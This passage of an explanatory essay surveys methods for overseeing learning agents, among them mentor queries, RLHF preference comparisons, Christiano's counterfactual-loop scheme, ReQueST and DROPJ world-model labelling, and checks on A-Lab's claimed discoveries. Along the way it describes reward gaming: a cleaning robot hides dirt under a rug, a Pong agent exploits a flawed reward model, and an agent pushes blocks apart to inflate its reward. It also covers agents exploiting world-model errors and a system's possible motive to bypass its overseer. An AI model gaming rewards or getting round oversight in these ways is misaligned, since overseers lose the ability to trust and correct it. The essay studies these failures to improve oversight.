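Su and colleagues tested this with simulated experts in runs of just over 300 decisions. In an artificial problem, the program stopped asking after about 100 decisions if it saw only the expert's choice, and after fewer than 30 if it also saw the resulting reward. On data about food, heart disease and medical images, it also asked most often at the start and gradually stopped.

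The safety guarantee in these tests was weak. With food, Δ was 0.5, which would allow the program to choose an angle that works 40 per cent of the time when another works 90 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable when the task is picking up a slice of banana. For a shortfall of one in a million, the formula allows at least ten trillion questions, so it no longer guarantees any reduction in questions. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is a linear function of the features. This was badly wrong for the medical images, where the best linear model of the rewards achieved only 10 per cent of the performance of the best linear classifier. The program did well there largely because it followed the experts.

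### A mentor who is safe, available and quick

The guarantees against catastrophe depend on how safe the mentor is. Even Kosoy's agent, which can manage with an unskilled mentor, needs one who never enters a trap. If the mentor has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, an agent with no regret will almost certainly cause one within 10,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe. Where no such mentor exists, they suggest it may be better to avoid the application.

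Su and colleagues allow for human error by assuming that an expert usually picks good actions but sometimes picks bad ones:

probability of an action ∝ exp(α × expected reward)

An expert with α = 0 chooses at random, and a higher α means better choices. With six actions and rewards of up to 1, the average loss from an expert's choice is at most 0.65 when α = 1 and at most 0.03 when α = 5. Asking a poor mentor can be worse than not asking. In the artificial problem, where α was 1, the two versions that followed the expert's choices earned less in total than a program that never asked.

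A good mentor in everyday situations may be a poor one when the agent needs help, because the agent asks mostly in unfamiliar situations, and these may be unfamiliar to the mentor too. For example, a cook may avoid mixing cleaning products out of habit, but have no habit to rely on when an agent asks what to do about a chemical spill, and so may choose badly.

In all these models, the mentor answers before anything else happens, so the proofs do not cover late answers. A robot that stops at the edge of wet stones can wait for its owner, but a car at 72 kilometres an hour travels 20 metres every second. A fast agent would have to ask while it could still wait safely, for instance before entering a tunnel where it could not pull over.

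The mentor's time is also limited. If each answer takes ten seconds, answering questions on 3 per cent of a million steps would take more than 80 hours. At 53 per cent, the rate in the table for ten dimensions, it would take about 37 working weeks. If most of the questions come at the beginning, a mentor supervising several new robots will also receive many of them at once.

A program can take this burden into account. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024) describes algorithms for robot-assisted feeding that use learned models of human workload to decide whether to ask for help or act alone. Acting alone to spare a busy mentor makes sense when a failure means dropping a piece of fruit, but when a failure would be catastrophic, the agent has reason to wait until the mentor is free.

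### Measuring familiarity

An agent that asks only in unfamiliar situations has to recognise them. In the two papers by Plaut and colleagues, this means measuring the distance to earlier situations in a way that reflects danger. In their example, two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a program that compared only the widths would wrongly treat the spots as alike. The agent doesn't need to identify why two situations differ, but its distance measure has to be right. Plaut and colleagues compare having such a measure to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

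An agent can cause trouble by treating familiar situations as new or new ones as familiar. If a moving shadow makes every tile of a lawn look new, the garden robot will ask constantly. The second error is more dangerous. In autumn, a pond covered with leaves may look to a camera much like a leafy lawn. The robot has many stored answers for leafy lawns, so it drives on without asking. Its owner would have seen the danger at once, but sees only the moves the robot asks about.

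The random questions in the 2024 algorithm provide a little protection, because the agent asks them even when everything seems familiar. If the robot asks about a random 3 per cent of its moves, there is a 3 per cent chance that it will ask its owner about the move that leads into the pond.

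## People who judge a small sample of behaviour

People can judge short samples of an agent's behaviour instead of answering its questions before it acts. A reward model, a program trained on their judgements, then predicts how they would rate the rest of the agent's behaviour. This takes far less human time than watching every action, but people give their judgements only after the agent has acted.

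### The problem of scalable oversight

Asking a mentor becomes impractical when an agent takes too many actions or acts too fast. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats this as one case of a wider problem, scalable oversight. Designers may know what they want, or be able to find out by asking someone, but be unable to ask often. The agent then has to extrapolate from a few answers and may do so badly.

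"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose real goal is to please a user who has spent a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend hours on every training attempt, so the designers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that pushes the dirt under a rug then passes this check but does badly at its real goal.

The paper also gives a formal version, called semi-supervised RL. The agent sees its reward for only a small share of its steps or attempts, but its final score counts them all. It could learn from that share alone, but very slowly. If people rate one attempt in 100 and the agent needs 1,000 rated attempts, it has to make 100,000. A reward model speeds this up by predicting the missing ratings.

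### Comparing pairs of clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made it practical to train agents built on large neural networks using human judgements of a small sample of their behaviour. Others had already trained agents using human ratings and rankings, but on much simpler tasks. The method suits behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot.

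Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts in a simulator, and an RL algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, software cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's behaviour, and a person picks the better clip, calls a tie or says they can't tell. The third fits the reward model to these answers by supervised learning.

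The reward model assigns a number to every step and adds up the numbers in each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is:

P = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. Then P is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. If the person chooses the second clip, training adjusts the model to raise the second total relative to the first. P depends only on the difference between the totals, as with the Elo ratings of two chess players. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the probability in this example to 0.71.

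"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" asked people to compare clips of behaviour because they gave comparisons more consistently than scores. The researchers also trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### An hour for a backflip

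The simulated robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. It flipped, landed upright and did it again. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons.

On eight standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game, at three to five seconds each, and the results varied:

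- In the racing game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the game's own score. The contractors had rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which random exploration seldom achieves.
- In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
- In most of the other games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of answers computed from the true score, or slightly worse.

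Each result with real people comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

Christiano and colleagues report that people saw less than 1 per cent of the agents' behaviour. In the Atari experiments, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, a total of 275,000 steps, or 0.55 per cent of the 50 million in a training run. In the abstract of the conference version, Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1 per cent. A whole run took about five hours of human work, while the overseer in the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues spent almost as long on the opening phase alone. At the US minimum wage, the comparisons cost about $36, against $25 for the computing, so there was little to gain from using fewer comparisons.

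### Why the judgements have to keep coming

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any. It repeated the same sequence of shots in endless rallies.

In this test a program made the comparisons from the true score, so human error did not cause the problem. It arose because the reward model was trained only on clips of the agent's early play, when the agent lost many points at Pong and won few. The model probably learned from these clips that missing the ball is bad, but learned little about scoring. The agent then maximised the part of the goal that the model had learned.

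Fresh comparisons can correct the reward model's errors because they show the agent's current behaviour. If the agent discovers a trick that the reward model overrates, training makes the trick more common. The trick then appears in the clips, people judge it worse than the alternatives, and the reward model lowers its prediction. The Blocker in Road Runner was not corrected in this way, and the agent went on exploiting its mistake.

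The judgements can become less frequent, though. In the Atari runs, people made 500 comparisons before training began, and the rate after T frames was then roughly proportional to:

5 million ÷ (T + 5 million)

By 5 million frames the rate had halved, and by 45 million it was down to a tenth. It never reached zero.

### Judging an act is not stopping it

Rating clips of past behaviour cannot stop a harmful act in progress. By the time a person sees a clip of a robot falling off a ledge, the fall has already happened. A bad rating makes another fall less likely, which is good enough in a simulator but may be too late on a real ledge. To prevent the first fall, people would have to judge behaviour before it happens, for example in an imagined clip.

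The clips also don't show every effect of the behaviour. The instructions told contractors to judge only what they could see in the clip, so a move that caused a crash ten seconds later could earn a good rating. The standard reward for the robot tasks included a penalty for straining the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed it because a person watching a video cannot see the strain. On real hardware, a robot trained this way might damage its motors and still get good ratings.

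### A human in the counterfactual loop

A system can also use predictions of human judgement to decide what to do. In Paul Christiano's "human in the counterfactual loop" scheme, described on Arbital, a system does what it predicts a person would say and consults the person on a tiny random share of its decisions. It acts on its prediction even in those cases, so the person's verdict can come long afterwards. The consultations provide training data for the predictor and keep the person in practice.

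The argument for the scheme depends on several premises. The predictor must be good enough, and Christiano does not claim that this holds for every system. He argues that predicting a person never takes more than human ability, so good enough predictors will exist by the time AI broadly matches people. The system must also be unable to tell which decisions a person will check, or its behaviour on those would be no guide to its behaviour on the rest. The person's considered judgement must be a sound standard, since even a perfect predictor would reproduce the person's mistakes. Finally, the system must have no motive to bypass the person, which Christiano thinks is a requirement for every form of oversight.

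If all this holds, the scheme might even be safer than direct approval, because it predicts what someone would say after hours of thought rather than after a hurried glance. The argument depends mostly on the first premise. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces Christiano's summary of his research grant on the idea, in which he warns that a wrong prediction of the operator could cause harm.

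### A disaster too rare to sample

Suppose such a system runs a warehouse and makes 100 million decisions, of which one in a million, or 100 in total, would start a fire. If a person checks about 1,000 of the decisions, the chance that they see even one of those 100 is about 0.1 per cent. On average, the system would start 100,000 fires for each fire-starting decision that a person checked.

The predictor therefore has to predict the person's objection without having seen an example, which may be possible. Christiano points out that anyone who has heard "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess what the speaker would think of a plan to drop them. A predictor with broad knowledge of people will predict that they object to fires. It is more likely to miss that the plan puts a pallet of batteries next to a heater, which a person who looked at the plan for an hour might notice.

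Random checks can't show that the predictor is reliable enough, either. If it makes no mistakes in 1,000 checks, its true error rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, which is 3,000 times the rate of the fires. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in a million, people would need about three million checks without a mistake, which would take 500,000 hours at ten minutes per check.

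According to Kumar, Christiano also suggests active learning, so that people review the most informative decisions. But if the system is confident that the pallet is safe, it will not flag it for review, just as the garden robot does not flag a pond covered with leaves.

Christiano's later essay *low stakes alignment* makes the limit explicit. Retraining on fresh data is enough, he argues, when no small number of decisions matters much. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, within a constant multiple of:

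ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from an earlier one, and T is the total number of decisions. If ρ is $1, k is 1,000 and T is ten billion, the average loss is around one cent per decision, ignoring the constant. If one decision can start a fire that costs $10 million, the formula allows an average loss of $100,000 per decision, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. Christiano treats such catastrophes as a separate problem. Even the one-cent figure relies on a proof for simpler learning problems, which he extends to neural networks by informal argument.

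### Using fewer human labels

Preference comparisons have since become a standard way to train large language models. In this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. Because there are so many answers to compare, developers have looked for ways to replace some of the people.

Another AI model can replace the human judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes how an AI evaluator picks the better answer, often by following written principles, and how its choices train the reward model. AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost. But any bias or overconfidence in the evaluator passes into the training, so many developers keep some human labels as a reference.

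Automatic scoring does not require anyone to compare answers. For example, a program can test whether computer code runs correctly. For text in general, *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) computes the reward from the probabilities that a second model assigns to the pieces of an answer, without human labels or an AI verdict. Such a score takes little enough computation to apply to every answer, but people would not necessarily want an answer to which another model assigns a high probability.

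*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combines AI and human labels. A language model first labels the better answer in every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The program then looks for pairs where the reward model's scores only weakly support the label or contradict it. It reverses the labels that the scores contradict most strongly and sends people a selection of the other doubtful pairs to label. It repeats the human labels in the training data to give them more weight, trains a new reward model and starts again.

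With 6 per cent of the usual human labels, Xu and colleagues raised the reward model's accuracy on a set of conversations from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent. With 7 per cent of the labels, they raised it on a set of summaries from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent. They then trained language models on the results and measured how often the models' answers beat those of a model without preference training.

| Source of labels | Wins, conversations (%) | Wins, summaries (%) |
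|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| AI, with some random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| AI, with targeted human labels | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| People only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

The procedure saves more than 90 per cent only if the program finds the right pairs. Repeating it without new human labels brought almost no improvement. The "human" answers came from existing datasets, and an AI model judged the final contest. As a safeguard, people check a sample of less than 0.1 per cent from the pairs on which the AI seems most reliable. This check would reveal a general misunderstanding of the task but would be unlikely to catch a rare error.

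Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to update the models as comparisons come in. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 answers, and 100 small networks predicted which of any two a person would prefer. The program then requested a comparison of the pair on which the predictions varied most. For instance, when the task is to say whether a comment is positive or negative, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is informative, while one between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." is not, because both answers mean the same thing.

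With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched a model that had learned from 200,000 collected in advance. If each comparison took 30 seconds, the human time would fall from about 1,670 hours to about 167. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but that extrapolates far beyond their data. A larger model trained on real human feedback, rather than people, made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment did not test how well the method works with tired or inconsistent raters. The direction of the result fits *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), which found that random selection does worse than adaptive selection when human judgements are scarce.

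### Dividing the judging between people and AI

These savings depend on people being able to correct the AI where it is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study of fact-checking, found that using the AI's confidence to choose between AI and human ratings gave better results than relying on either alone. A broader test, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9 per cent of the items.

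In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 items from tasks closer to real oversight, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Groups of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time and the AI model Sonnet 65.3 per cent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0 per cent. But the rules the researchers tried for choosing between people and AI did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone.

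Showing people the AI's suggestions did not solve this. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7 per cent of the time, while groups who saw three suggested answers were right only 20.6 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not prove that the suggestions caused the drop, but the same pattern appeared with unsafe plans for AI agents. Unaided groups missed about 10 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans, and groups with suggested answers missed about 19 per cent. Jain and colleagues had seen similar over-reliance when they displayed the AI's verdict and explanation, and less when they displayed only search results and evidence.

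## People who judge imagined behaviour before it happens

A person can judge an act before it happens if the agent first shows what it might do. This requires a world model, a learned model of the agent's surroundings like the one in model-based RL. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes such a method, called ReQueST. ReQueST generates short sequences of imagined behaviour for a person to label. The agent acts only after this training is finished, so slow answers do no harm.

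### How ReQueST works

The first step is to record what happens when someone or something acts in the environment, and to train the world model on the recordings. The model can then estimate how likely any imagined sequence is:

probability of a sequence ∝ probability of its first state × probability of each later state, given the state and action before it

In the second step, the program composes imagined sequences and the person labels each change of state as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model, here a group of four neural networks, learns to predict these labels. Each label has a fixed value, so:

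predicted reward = P(good) × value of good + P(unsafe) × value of unsafe + P(neutral) × value of neutral

In one test, good behaviour was worth 1, unsafe behaviour −10 and neutral behaviour 0. If the networks' average prediction is that a move has a 70 per cent chance of being good, a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe and a 20 per cent chance of being neutral, its predicted reward is 0.7 − 1, or −0.3. The agent will therefore avoid the move even though it is probably good.

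The person keeps labelling until satisfied with what the reward model has learned. In the third step, the agent uses both models to plan, through a method called model predictive control. It searches for the imagined route with the highest predicted reward, takes the first part of it in reality, and plans again from where it ends up. The reward model scores these plans without a person checking them.

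The first step can be dangerous, because Reddy and colleagues collected their recordings with random actions, which may cause accidents. They point out that one world model can serve many tasks, so this risk need not be repeated for each one. They also suggest using safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead of random actions.

### Choosing what to imagine

Ideally, the program would show the person the sequence whose labels would most improve the finished agent. That sequence is infeasible to compute, so Reddy and colleagues used four simpler criteria and generated a separate sequence for each.

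Showing the person the imagined behaviour that the reward model rates highest lets them correct any mistakes before the agent can exploit them. Showing the behaviour it rates lowest adds examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary recordings, and lets the person check that the model rates them correctly.

The program measures disagreement among the four networks by how far each network's probabilities are from the group's average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose two networks give a move a 90 per cent probability of being unsafe and two give it 10 per cent, with neutral as the only alternative. The disagreement is then about 0.37. If all four give it 50 per cent, the disagreement is zero, even though each prediction is uncertain.

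Novelty is high when a sequence differs from those the person has already labelled. The program compares every new state with every old one, gives each pair a score of −e^(−distance), and averages the scores. A pair scores −1 if the states are identical and −0.05 if they are a distance of 3 apart. This measure is useful early on, when the networks estimate their own uncertainty poorly.

A sequence that maximises one of these criteria may be impossible or incomprehensible. The program therefore maximises:

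score on the criterion + λ × log(probability of the sequence)

A high λ keeps the sequence realistic, while a low λ lets the program consider less realistic ones. The best setting depended on the task. In a car racing game, unrealistic sequences were hard to interpret, and the method worked best when every imagined step followed the world model's predictions.

### Tests with simulated users

The clearest safety result comes from a simple navigation task, in which the agent had to reach a goal on a square map and avoid a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training but near it in the final test. For comparison, Reddy and colleagues trained other agents using labels only for states those agents had actually visited. These agents rarely came across the trap in training. Their reward models detected none of the unsafe states, and the agents failed in 75 per cent of tests. ReQueST's reward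 model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

The high-reward criterion also exposed an error in the early reward model. The goal was up and to the right of the starting point, and the model predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. The program therefore generated imagined behaviour that put the agent in the far corner, and the label "neutral" corrected the error.

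This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A program supplied the labels, and Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement by hand, so the world model could not be wrong about them. Each imagined sequence was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, including the inside of the trap. The test therefore shows that asking about unvisited places is useful if the world model represents them correctly. When the agent started from the same place in the test as in training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, and sometimes did worse.

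The racing game was harder because the world model had to learn from images, but ReQueST again beat the comparison methods. Leaving out the low-reward criterion hurt performance most, since the training data then contained few examples of the car leaving the road. In the navigation task, only the disagreement criterion was essential. In a third test, with handwritten digits, the novelty criterion helped at first but later slowed learning by producing digits that looked much the same.

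### A 3D world with human raters

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, a team mostly from DeepMind, tested ReQueST with real people in a more realistic setting. The agent had a first-person view of a simulated arena and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

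Twenty contractors first explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions not to fall, and produced about 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds. The raters then watched imagined clips and drew a curve under each one to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. They rated 500 clips of random behaviour and 200 that the program had composed for high or low predicted reward. The whole process took 170 hours of human work. Showing the world model how the arena behaves took 94 per cent of that time, and the ten hours of rating, which told the agent what people want, made up the rest.

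An agent trained by ordinary RL learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. The ReQueST agent ate two, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half its attempts.

All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by contractors making the recordings. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent them, and they argue that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. At a real cliff, though, each fall would have been an accident with a person at the controls. The safest source of recordings is work that people already do, because filming it adds no new risk.

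In another version of the arena, the distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The ordinary RL agent pushed them apart to give itself a permanently high reward and hardly ate any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. Its reward came from a model of human ratings, so moving the blocks did not increase it.

The method was also slow. Every 50 steps, the agent imagined 128 possible plans and chose the best. With 50 machines working in parallel, this took about 15 minutes for each 15-second episode, 60 times too slow to control a real robot in real time. A 900-step episode involved 18 rounds of planning and 2,304 imagined plans, more than three times the number of clips that people rated in all of training.

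### A robot that has never seen a cliff

Rahtz and colleagues showed that ReQueST can teach an agent to avoid falling even when its training recordings contain no falls. They removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new world model and collected new ratings, and the agent's safety did not change significantly. The remaining recordings still showed the edge from nearby, and the raters had instructions to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to it. The agent could therefore learn to keep away from the edge even if the world model could not predict a fall correctly.

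The result would be different if the recordings had never shown an edge. Suppose the garden robot moves to a clifftop garden, where the cliff cuts into the lawn between the robot and its charger. The way round takes 30 moves, while a straight line would take 12 but goes over the edge. The owner has recorded the robot only on the front lawn.

The world model was trained on examples of grass followed by more grass, so it predicts that the lawn continues. In the imagined clip, the robot rolls across level ground and reaches the charger. The owner labels this as good, which is correct for what the clip shows. If reaching the charger earns 50 points and each move loses 1, the straight line is worth 38 points and the way round is worth 20. The robot therefore chooses the straight line and drives off the cliff.

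None of the four criteria for choosing clips prevents this. If clips are chosen for high predicted reward, the owner sees the fatal route and approves it. Choosing for low predicted reward brings up only dangers that the reward model already scores badly, such as the pond. Disagreement and novelty don't flag the route either, because the imagined pictures look like ordinary lawn. The owner could label a thousand clips without learning that anything was wrong. An owner who recognised the spot might object that there is a cliff there, but only from memory, because the clip doesn't show it.

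A few recordings in which the owner drives the robot towards the edge and turns back in time could solve the problem, but only if the robot can be seen approaching the danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a single movement of the gripper would break the cup. They suggest that the model could learn from plastic cups, in the hope that it would generalise to porcelain. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) built a successor to ReQueST. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, they likewise recommend including past failures or controlled accidents, such as a car stopping gently against foam barriers, although people can only stage dangers they already know about.

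### Judging an unclear picture

Even when the recordings cover a danger, the imagined clip may not show it clearly. In the experiment by Rahtz and colleagues, apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. If no blocks were visible in the first frame, the world model generated some in arbitrary places, so the researchers always started the agent facing the blocks.

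Raters were told to give a score of zero to any clip too blurred to make out. This is sensible for labelling apples but risky for labelling hazards, because a badly drawn cliff gets the same score as a blank wall. Giving unclear clips a lower score would be more cautious, but the agent would then avoid everything the model draws badly, including some apples.

Rahtz and colleagues also could not use the world model to establish that an agent was safe, because its predictions did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the arena closely enough. Instead, they chose the settings for the reward model by running agents in the arena and seeing how well they did. They acknowledge that nobody could do this for a real-world task, where the tests might cause the accidents the method is supposed to prevent.

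Even a sharp, accurate clip is useless if the person judging it does not understand what it shows. Reddy and colleagues doubt that people could usefully label behaviour in tasks with very long-term consequences, such as managing a public transport system or planning a course of drug treatment. Rahtz and colleagues expect people to recognise the dangers in tasks of current practical interest, but warn that future systems may tamper with their surroundings in ways that people cannot recognise.

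### Letting a person explore the imagined world

DROPJ, the successor to ReQueST, lets the person choose what to imagine. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that ReQueST took more than three minutes to compose one 50-step clip of their racing game, so a user had to wait about four hours for the 75 clips that gave the best result. With DROPJ, the person instead spends five minutes playing the game inside the world model and drives off the road on purpose. This hurts nobody because the driving is simulated, and a person who understands the task can find informative situations quickly.

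The program then cuts the imagined drives into pairs of clips. For each pair, the person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. The answers become training targets for the reward model:

- If only the first clip is safe, the target probability that the person prefers it is 1.
- If both are safe and the person prefers the first, the target is 0.75.
- If both are unsafe, or equally good, the target is 0.5.

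The reward model therefore learns to give safety more weight than speed. The best version needed 500 comparisons, about 66 minutes of work. Its car slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences, but it scored lower than the best of those cars.

An ordinary RL agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while it learned, and the DROPJ agent spent none. But this count leaves out the 600 games that Kazantzidis and colleagues first played themselves to train the world model, including some in which they deliberately left the road. As in the 3D arena, the unsafe events had moved from the agent's training to the recordings. This is an improvement if the people making the recordings can keep accidents few and mild.

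The car coped surprisingly well with a poor world model. With only 25 recorded games to learn from, the model could barely generate a bend, yet the car's performance and safety declined only moderately. With 10 games, the car could no longer plan properly. It coped when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both. It had probably learned that grey is safe and green is not, and no clip from the original game could have shown that this rule was wrong.

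### Agents that practise inside a world model

World models have since become accurate enough for an agent to do nearly all its practice inside one. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft. The researchers trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and taught the agent to copy the players. The agent then improved by trial and error entirely inside the world model. It was the first to find diamonds in the game after learning only from recordings. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 attempts, each an hour long, and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29 per cent.

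Nobody has to approve actions during such practice, because they don't affect the outside world. Nobody judged the imagined behaviour either. The agent's reward model learned from a record of what the players had achieved, such as collecting a particular item. Hafner and colleagues did have a person test the world model by playing inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. This test is a form of supervision, but it checks the imagined world instead of the agent, and it can reveal only the errors the player happens to run into. The model's memory lasted less than ten seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

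Dreamer 4 also has the cliff problem. When Hafner and colleagues left out all recordings of the Nether, an underworld full of lava, the world model predicted scenes there poorly. They then added videos of the Nether and another unfamiliar region, without records of the players' key presses. In those regions, the model reached roughly three quarters of the accuracy it had with full records. This suggests an easier way to cover dangers, since existing footage of accidents might teach a model about events that nobody wants to stage.

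An agent that practises in imagination will also exploit the model's mistakes. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explains that small errors can build up over a long imagined sequence and that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the model wrongly predicts an excellent result for 1 per cent of plans. A person who checks plans at random will find an error in about one of every 100. But an agent that compares 128 plans has a 72 per cent chance of including at least one such plan, and it will prefer that plan to the sound ones. The agent's choices are therefore much less reliable than a random check suggests.

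Hafner and colleagues took two precautions against errors in the world model. They did not train it on extra examples of success, because these would have made its predictions too optimistic, and they penalised the agent for playing very differently from people. The penalty limits how far the agent can exploit an error, but also how far it can improve on the people it learns from.

Wang and colleagues note that an agent can keep biases it picked up from the world model during practice, even if it no longer uses the model afterwards. They also warn that a prediction can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. Better graphics might therefore make human judges too trusting, since raters can see that a blurred clip is missing something but have no such clue when a sharp picture shows a lawn where there is really a cliff.

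Some newer robot systems do without human judges during practice. *SafeDojo*, for example, learns from data what counts as unsafe, so engineers do not have to write the rules by hand. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), one model produces a video of what the robot should achieve and the actions to get there. A second model, which is no longer being trained, predicts what those actions would do. Training reduces the difference between the two predictions without further trials on a real robot or labels for success. This can correct a robot whose actions do not match its plan. But if neither model's training data included a cliff, both may predict level ground, and training will not correct the error.

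## Software that chooses the next laboratory experiment

In an automated laboratory, software proposes an experiment, machines run it and measure the result, and the software uses the result to update its model and choose the next experiment. This is active learning, except that the answers come from instruments instead of people. Because the experiments test the model's predictions on real materials, their results can correct errors that simulated practice inside the model cannot.

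A person can supervise this cycle by approving the goal, such as which substances the laboratory should try to make, and by deciding which materials the machines may use. They can also approve each batch of experiments before it runs, or check what the software concludes from the measurements. A dangerous ingredient can injure someone at once. If the software draws a wrong conclusion, there is no visible accident, but it may base many later experiments on that error.

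### A-Lab's 17 days

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States, makes inorganic powders by mixing simpler ones and heating them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day campaign in which the lab tested 353 recipes for several dozen compounds that computer calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so.

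For each target, a program trained on published recipes proposes up to five starting recipes, based on similar known compounds. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours at the chosen temperature, grind the product and scan it with X-rays for eight minutes. Other programs then estimate which substances the product contains and how much of each. If the target makes up more than half of the product, the attempt counts as a success. If not, a planning program looks for ingredients that avoid the reactions that went wrong.

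People set the goal and controlled the materials. They excluded radioactive elements, as well as mercury and arsenic because of their toxicity, and chose only targets that should be stable in air. They filled the powder bottles, cleaned sample holders and dealt with hardware faults. They did not have to approve each recipe. The software interpreted the X-ray scans during the campaign, and people analysed some of the poor results by hand.

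The paper, originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71 per cent.

### What the X-ray patterns could not prove

A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which produces a pattern of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, a chemist or a program adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. A good match doesn't prove that the model is right, because different crystals can produce nearly the same pattern.

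Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their co-workers went through A-Lab's results by hand. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 36 compounds that the original paper counted as full successes, two of which had needed human help, and found at least one of these problems in 35 of them:

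| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very badly | 18 |
| The model used for the fit differs from the predicted structure | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correct but already known | 3 |

The most common problem involves disorder, in which two metals share the same positions in a crystal at random instead of occupying separate positions in a regular pattern. The database behind A-Lab's targets contains only ordered structures, because disorder is hard to calculate. It can therefore list an ordered compound as undiscovered when chemists have known the disordered version for decades.

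One supposed discovery contained tin, antimony, lead and oxygen. Leeman and colleagues could explain its diffraction pattern with tin oxide and a known disordered compound. For another compound, containing magnesium, vanadium, copper and oxygen, the peak that would have revealed the predicted order lies at 9.3 degrees. A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees, so the data could not settle whether the compound had that order.

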